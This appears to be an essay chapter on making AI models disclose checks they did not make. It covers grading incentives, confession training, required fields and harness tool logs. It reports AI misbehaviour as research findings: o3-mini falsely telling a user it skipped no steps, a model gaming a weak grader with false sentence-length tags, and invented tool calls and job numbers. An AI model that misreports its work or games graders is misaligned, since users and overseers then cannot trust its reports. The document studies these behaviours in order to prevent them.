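Openness may make readers less willing to trust or use an assistant. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. Disclosing AI use is different from admitting a missing check, but hedging had a similar effect in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. People who saw "I'm not sure, but" were less willing to use the system than people who saw plain answers (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale), even though they gave more correct answers. "It's not clear, but" did not reduce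 willingness to use the system.

If users give lower ratings to an assistant that admits what it couldn't check, a company that compares two versions by user ratings could drop the one that served its users better. But some users appreciate candor. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a participant whose AI agent had invented some courses said it should have answered "I don't know" or provided a link. People may value an admission more once they have caught an assistant making something up.

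Disclosure can also affect the adviser. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel that exaggerating was acceptable.

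A company might feel licensed by disclosure to decide that an assistant which says "I couldn't search for earlier copies" no longer needs an image search. A model could also learn to write that sentence instead of making a check it could have made, whether or not it feels licensed to. Developers can test for this by giving a model the same questions with and without an instruction to disclose missing checks, then counting its tool calls. If the model makes fewer calls with the instruction, disclosure has begun to replace checks.

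### An experiment on the missing sentence

An experiment on process disclosure has to separate the effect of naming a missing check from the effect of sounding unsure. Suppose each participant plays the editor from the earlier example and judges 40 pictures of floods, 32 recent and 8 old. The assistant has looked only at the pictures and calls all 40 real. For each picture, the editor can publish it, drop it, or pay for a reverse image search that shows whether it is old.

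Participants would see one of six versions of the assistant's answers, which combine two ways of stating confidence with three statements about process.

| Statement that accompanies "This is real" | No probability | With "about 80 percent likely" |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral remark about the picture | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| "I couldn't search for earlier copies." | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| The same, with what an earlier copy would show and how to look for one | Version 5 | Version 6 |

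The neutral remark should be as long as the disclosures it replaces, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises readers' confidence. In the last four versions, only half of the answers would include the disclosure, spread evenly across recent and old pictures. The other half would include the neutral remark, and researchers could measure the implied truth effect by comparing these answers with those for the same pictures in the first two versions.

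The main measure would be the share of the old pictures that people publish without a search. If that share is 70 percent with the neutral remark, about 140 people per version would be enough to detect a fall to 60 percent, assuming the usual statistical standards and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions. Detecting an implied truth effect of 3 percentage points would take about 1,400 people per version, so a small experiment could find the benefit of disclosure but miss this effect.

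Half of the participants should face the large loss from publishing a false picture and half the small one, with enough people in each half to analyze it separately. Paying for the search is the best choice when the loss is large, and publishing at once is best when it is small. A good disclosure would therefore lead to more searches in the first group without discouraging the second group from publishing.

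A separate group would see only plain answers and then tick the checks they think the assistant made. This would test the first premise of the argument for disclosure, that a plain answer implies the assistant made the usual checks. Since people report remembering labels they never saw, the list should include an implausible check, such as phoning the photographer, to show how many people tick boxes at random.

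Researchers could add a version that uses the four-part report Zhu and colleagues designed for models whose tools have failed. The report gives the status of the task, the evidence, the limitation and the next action. They used it to test what models write, but it could also show whether readers prefer a fixed form to a sentence. Repeating the task with the same people over several weeks would show whether they stop reading either one.

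If people who read "I couldn't search for earlier copies" published less but searched no more often, regardless of what they stood to lose, that would count heavily against process disclosure. They would be treating the sentence as a longer way of saying "I'm not sure", and the assistant could use the shorter statement instead.

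## Getting accurate disclosures through training, prompts and logs

A disclosure such as "I couldn't search for earlier copies" helps readers only if it is true and the assistant includes it. The model can write it in its answer or in a field that the developer requires, or the harness can generate it from its record of the tool calls.

| Where the disclosure comes from | How it works | Cost | Typical failure |
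|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | Training or a standing instruction leads the model to mention missing checks | A sentence for the user to read | The model leaves out the gap or invents a check |
| A required field | The model must choose a value, such as "searched" or "not searched" | A short instruction, and a program to read the field | The model skips the field, fills it in wrongly, or has no field for the gap |
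| The harness's record | The harness logs every tool call and its result | Engineering work, and storage of what users asked | The record shows that a call ran, but not that it was the right check |

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so models tend to acquire whatever habits the tests reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10 percent sure of an answer should still guess, because the guess earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because this kind of grading still rewards a guess when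 the search finds nothing.

They propose to penalize wrong answers and to include the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

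| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, *t* = 0.75 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |

The editor in the earlier example gains 10 points from a true picture and loses 100 from a false one. The penalty is ten times the reward, so *t* is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

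In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later tried the rule on four leading models from late 2025. They describe a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question included a penalty of 1 for errors, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

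The experiment also shows that prompting alone had a limited effect. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-answer method, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

Even a model that followed the rule perfectly might not disclose missing checks, because the rule teaches it when to withhold an answer, and disclosure is mostly about what to add when it gives one. If *t* is 0.75 and the assistant has an 80 percent chance of being right about the flood picture, it should answer. It earns the same 0.20 whether or not it mentions that it couldn't search for earlier copies.

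### A grader without the tool log

Kalai and colleagues don't discuss invented checks, which can also raise a model's score if the grader sees only the answer. Penalties for invented checks must be large if the grader rarely catches them. Suppose the grader gives one extra point for a reported search for earlier copies, but catches 5 percent of invented searches from their wording and deducts *m* points for those instead. An invented search then earns 0.95 − 0.05*m* extra points on average, while admitting that no search was done earns none. The admission scores higher on average only if *m* is above 19.

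Making the penalty very large would not work, because a grader who relies on wording will also accuse some models that really did search. If this too happens 5 percent of the time, a true report of a real search earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, so the penalty that removes the gain from inventing a search also removes the gain from reporting a real one. No other penalty would help, because this grader treats real and invented searches alike.

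When the grader has the log, a penalty of 1 is more than enough. If it now catches 95 percent of invented searches and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones, an invented search earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average, and a real one earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. So a developer who wants to reward checking should give the grader the log before adjusting the penalties.

### Asking a model whether it skipped steps

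Developers could also ask the model to confirm that it made every check, and reward it for confirming. This could teach the model to confirm even when it had not made every check, which would make its statements about checks less reliable than if nobody had asked.

In one example, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to work out by hand what a short program would print, without skipping any steps, and then to determine whether it had skipped any. The program looks for the factors of 6,340,427 by trying each number in turn from 2 upwards. The number equals 1,861 × 3,407, so the program would find its first factor on the 1,860th try. In the most blatant case, o3-mini made a few quick tests, decided that the number was prime, and recognized in its reasoning that it had skipped steps. It then told the user that it had skipped none.

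The program contained a false comment, "test with a prime number". When Halstead and Westover removed it, o3-mini still called the number prime almost every time, but it lied much less often about having tried every factor. They think the comment made the model more confident that the full procedure would have given the same answer. If so, an assistant may be most likely to claim falsely that it searched for earlier copies of a picture when it is already confident that the picture is new, which is also when nobody will think to run the search.

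Halstead and Westover's explanation is that the grader used in this part of OpenAI's training doesn't see the model's reasoning, so a model may lose points for disobeying the user if it admits taking a shortcut and may lose nothing if it denies it. To test this, they compared o1-preview, which they say OpenAI released without that training stage, with the later o1. Across five versions of the prompt, their table lists lies in 61 of 151 trials for o1-preview and 123 of 150 for o1. Their text gives much lower rates, 6.7 and 27 percent, which the table doesn't support. The difference is large, but it can't be attributed to this stage with confidence because o1 may have had other additional training. They also consider whether the model took such an absurd request as an invitation to pretend.

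The example is a good reason not to reward a model just for saying "I skipped nothing." The steps o3-mini skipped were reasoning steps, which tool logs don't record. The example is a weaker objection to asking models about their tool use, because a grader can look up whether an image search ran.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach to the same problem. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

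OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This seems to be a share of all responses, not only those with misbehavior. If the model misbehaved in 40 percent of its responses, for example, it would have left 11 percent of its misbehavior unconfessed.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader, which was bad at counting, often accepted this. Although the same grader scored the confessions, they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

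*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of success. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. It scores higher by cheating. In the confession, denying the cheating may again have a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. But if the model admits it, it can show exactly how it cheated, and admitting scores higher than denying if the grader accepts such evidence more than half the time.

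This kind of training is also the best reply to the worry about o3-mini, because the model would not be penalized on its answer for admitting that it had skipped most of the numbers. The same applies to an invented image search, which would be especially easy to admit convincingly because the model would only have to point out that it had no such tool.

The argument is less convincing when the model reports that nothing went wrong. The grader then has no admission to verify and must look for faults itself, which may be as hard as grading the original answer. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized its mistake. An assistant that never considered whether the flood picture might be old would probably not list searching for earlier copies as a goal, so its confession could omit that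 check and still be sincere. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that because a confession has a rigid structure, a model might give honest answers to the questions they ask "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". For common requests, a developer could reduce the problem by adding the usual checks to the list.

Confessions also come too late to serve as disclosures. The harness prompts the model for one after the answer is complete, and OpenAI presents the method as a way for developers to monitor models. If an assistant falsely tells a user that it ran an image search, a confession in the company's files does not help that user. A harness could instead get the confession before displaying the answer and use it to correct the answer, but users would have to wait while the model wrote the confession. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the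 model on a relatively small scale.

### Fields the model must fill in

A required field is a much easier way to separate the admission from the answer. Sethi and colleagues, for instance, tested a one-line retrieval status that removed most dishonest responses without any training.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, requires the model to label each factual statement in its answer by its source, using six categories adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. These include direct tool output, inference from tool output, and absence, which means a search found nothing. "The sign reads 'Bakery'" and "the street is probably in this town" would then have different labels, even if both sounded equally certain in the answer.

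About 92 percent of Claude's responses included the required labels, compared with 88 percent of GPT-4's and 85 percent of open models'. Basu's program treats an unlabeled response as unsupported, which is cautious but makes some well-supported answers look baseless. A model can also label an inference as tool output, and the program may not detect the error. Labels like these are therefore most useful when a program can compare them with something the model didn't write.

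### What a record of tool calls proves

In Basu's system, the harness runs the tool, so it can write a receipt that records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives. If the model cites a search that never ran, there is no valid receipt for that search. If the model writes "I found no earlier copies", the system checks that the search returned zero results.

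On 1,800 artificial examples, the program caught 94.2 percent of invented tool calls and 91.3 percent of false statements that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of sound answers and added less than 15 milliseconds of delay. But Basu inserted the errors systematically, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch.

In a test with live models, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sits between a model and its tools and logs whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed, or never ran because the tool rejected the request. A small language model then looks for claims in the reply that an action succeeded, and the program checks them against the log. In 60 live runs, the program flagged 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also 13 of 34 sound ones. If 5 in 100 replies were unsupported,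 it would flag about 41 of the 100 at these rates. Only about 5 of those flags would be correct, so an assistant that withheld every flagged reply would be very annoying to use.

The hard part is interpreting the reply, because the log is exact. A harness can avoid much of this difficulty by using the log to write the statement about checks, instead of letting the model write it and then trying to catch mistakes.

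Even an exact log proves only a few things. Suppose its only entry for the flood picture is a web search at 14:02 for the name on the shop sign, with eight results. This proves that the search ran and, if the log covers every tool the model can use, that no image search did. It doesn't show that searching for the shop's name was the right check, that the eight pages were accurate, or that the model read them correctly. Basu lists similar limits, including subtly misleading paraphrases, faulty reasoning and tools that return wrong data.

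A citation and a log can also both be valid without supporting the statement that the user reads, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts*. If the user uploaded two flood pictures and the assistant ran an image search on only one, the log would contain a real search but would not show that the other had been checked. Hu and colleagues therefore tie each claim to the exact passage that supports it and to the tool calls that led to it. For pictures, a harness could at least record which file each search used.

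### Correctness in the tool layer

A model can report its tool's result accurately and still tell the user something false. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, Shanto and Ramanan (2026) built a chat assistant for a system that produces mathematical proofs about clinical data. Users could start a proof and later ask the assistant to "check my status". The system had a separate server for each of three statistical tests, and the model had to specify which one the status tool should query. When the model left this out, the tool queried a default server. This was often the wrong server, and it returned a message that it had no such job.

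This happened in 267 cases in which the user's job did exist. In 252 of them, the models gave up after one call. None of those 252 replies claimed success, but 102 falsely told users that their job did not exist, when the call had shown only that it wasn't on one server.

All 252 replies also carried the label "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover" (CoSMeTIC is the proof system). Ordinary code added the labels, so the model couldn't alter them, but the code added this one whenever any tool had run, even if the call had failed. Shanto and Ramanan conclude that a label should be based on the outcome of a call rather than on the fact that a call took place. In seven other cases, models reported results without calling any tool, and the code correctly marked the replies as not backed.

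Honesty training would not have stopped calls from reaching the wrong server. Shanto and Ramanan fixed the problem by having the tool look up the type of test in the stored record of the user's job, and the number of these errors fell from 198 to zero across their three main models. Having no default also worked better than having a plausible one. Another tool in the same system had no default and returned a message that the type was required. One model called it 24 times in that setup without ever reaching the wrong server, and in four cases it then found the type itself and succeeded.

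An image search could fail in the same way. Suppose the tool has a setting for the region it covers, the model leaves it blank, and the tool searches only American websites for a photo of a flood in Spain. The model then truthfully reports that the search found no earlier copies. To prevent this, the tool could require a region, or the harness could fill one in from the user's settings and record it.

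The tool layer can't fix every error. Llama 3 8B invented the job number 12345 in 75 download requests, all of which failed because the server had no record of it. Shanto and Ramanan also tested only open models, with 82 requests, and did not test failures that gave no error signal, such as outdated or garbled data.

They also tried replacing the model's description of tool results with fixed templates. The share of requests completed rose by 2.7 percentage points for the strongest of the three main models and by 10 for the weakest. They measured completion by checking for expected keywords, which probably favors fixed wording. Still, a template loses very little when the sentence is as predictable as "I couldn't search for earlier copies", and it prevents the model from reporting a search it never ran.

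### A display for the flooded street

An assistant can combine all three sources. Suppose the assistant with the flood picture has a web search and no tools for pictures. Its answer could read:

> This is probably your town's flood from Tuesday. I couldn't search for earlier copies, so it could be an older picture; a reverse image search may show whether it is. The shop sign matches a bakery on Mill Street, and local news reports flooding there.
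>
> *Show what was checked*

The second sentence is the disclosure. It belongs in the answer itself so that it is included when someone pastes the answer into the group chat. A user who selects the last line would see the full record.

| Check | What happened | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Web search for the shop's name | Ran at 14:02, eight results | Harness |
| Web search for news of the flood | Timed out at 14:02; ran at 14:03, five results | Harness |
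| Search for earlier copies of the picture | Not run: no image search available | Harness |
| Metadata, Content Credentials and watermark | Not run: no tool available to read them | Harness |
| Comparison of the sign with the bakery | The names match; buildings not compared | Model |

To produce this, the developer lists the usual checks for questions about pictures. After the model's last tool call, the harness compares the list with its log and marks each check as completed, failed or not run. It gives the marked list to the model, which fills in a field with the missing check that matters most for the question. The harness then inserts the developer's wording for that check into the answer. The model still has to judge which gap matters, but it can't claim a search that isn't in the log. If the model leaves the field empty, the harness can default to the wording about searching for earlier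 copies, unless the log shows that search succeeded.

The last column of the record shows which information the harness logged and which only the model can report. No tool compared the sign with the bakery, so the user has to trust the model's report in that row or look at the sign. The row gives the names and what remains to compare, so the sign is easy to check.

The developer has to keep the list up to date. If the company later connects an image search, the harness will record its results, and the old sentence will no longer appear after a successful search. But a log entry with zero results doesn't show how much of the web the search covers. The developer has to include that in the new sentence: "I found no earlier copies, but this search doesn't cover most social media."
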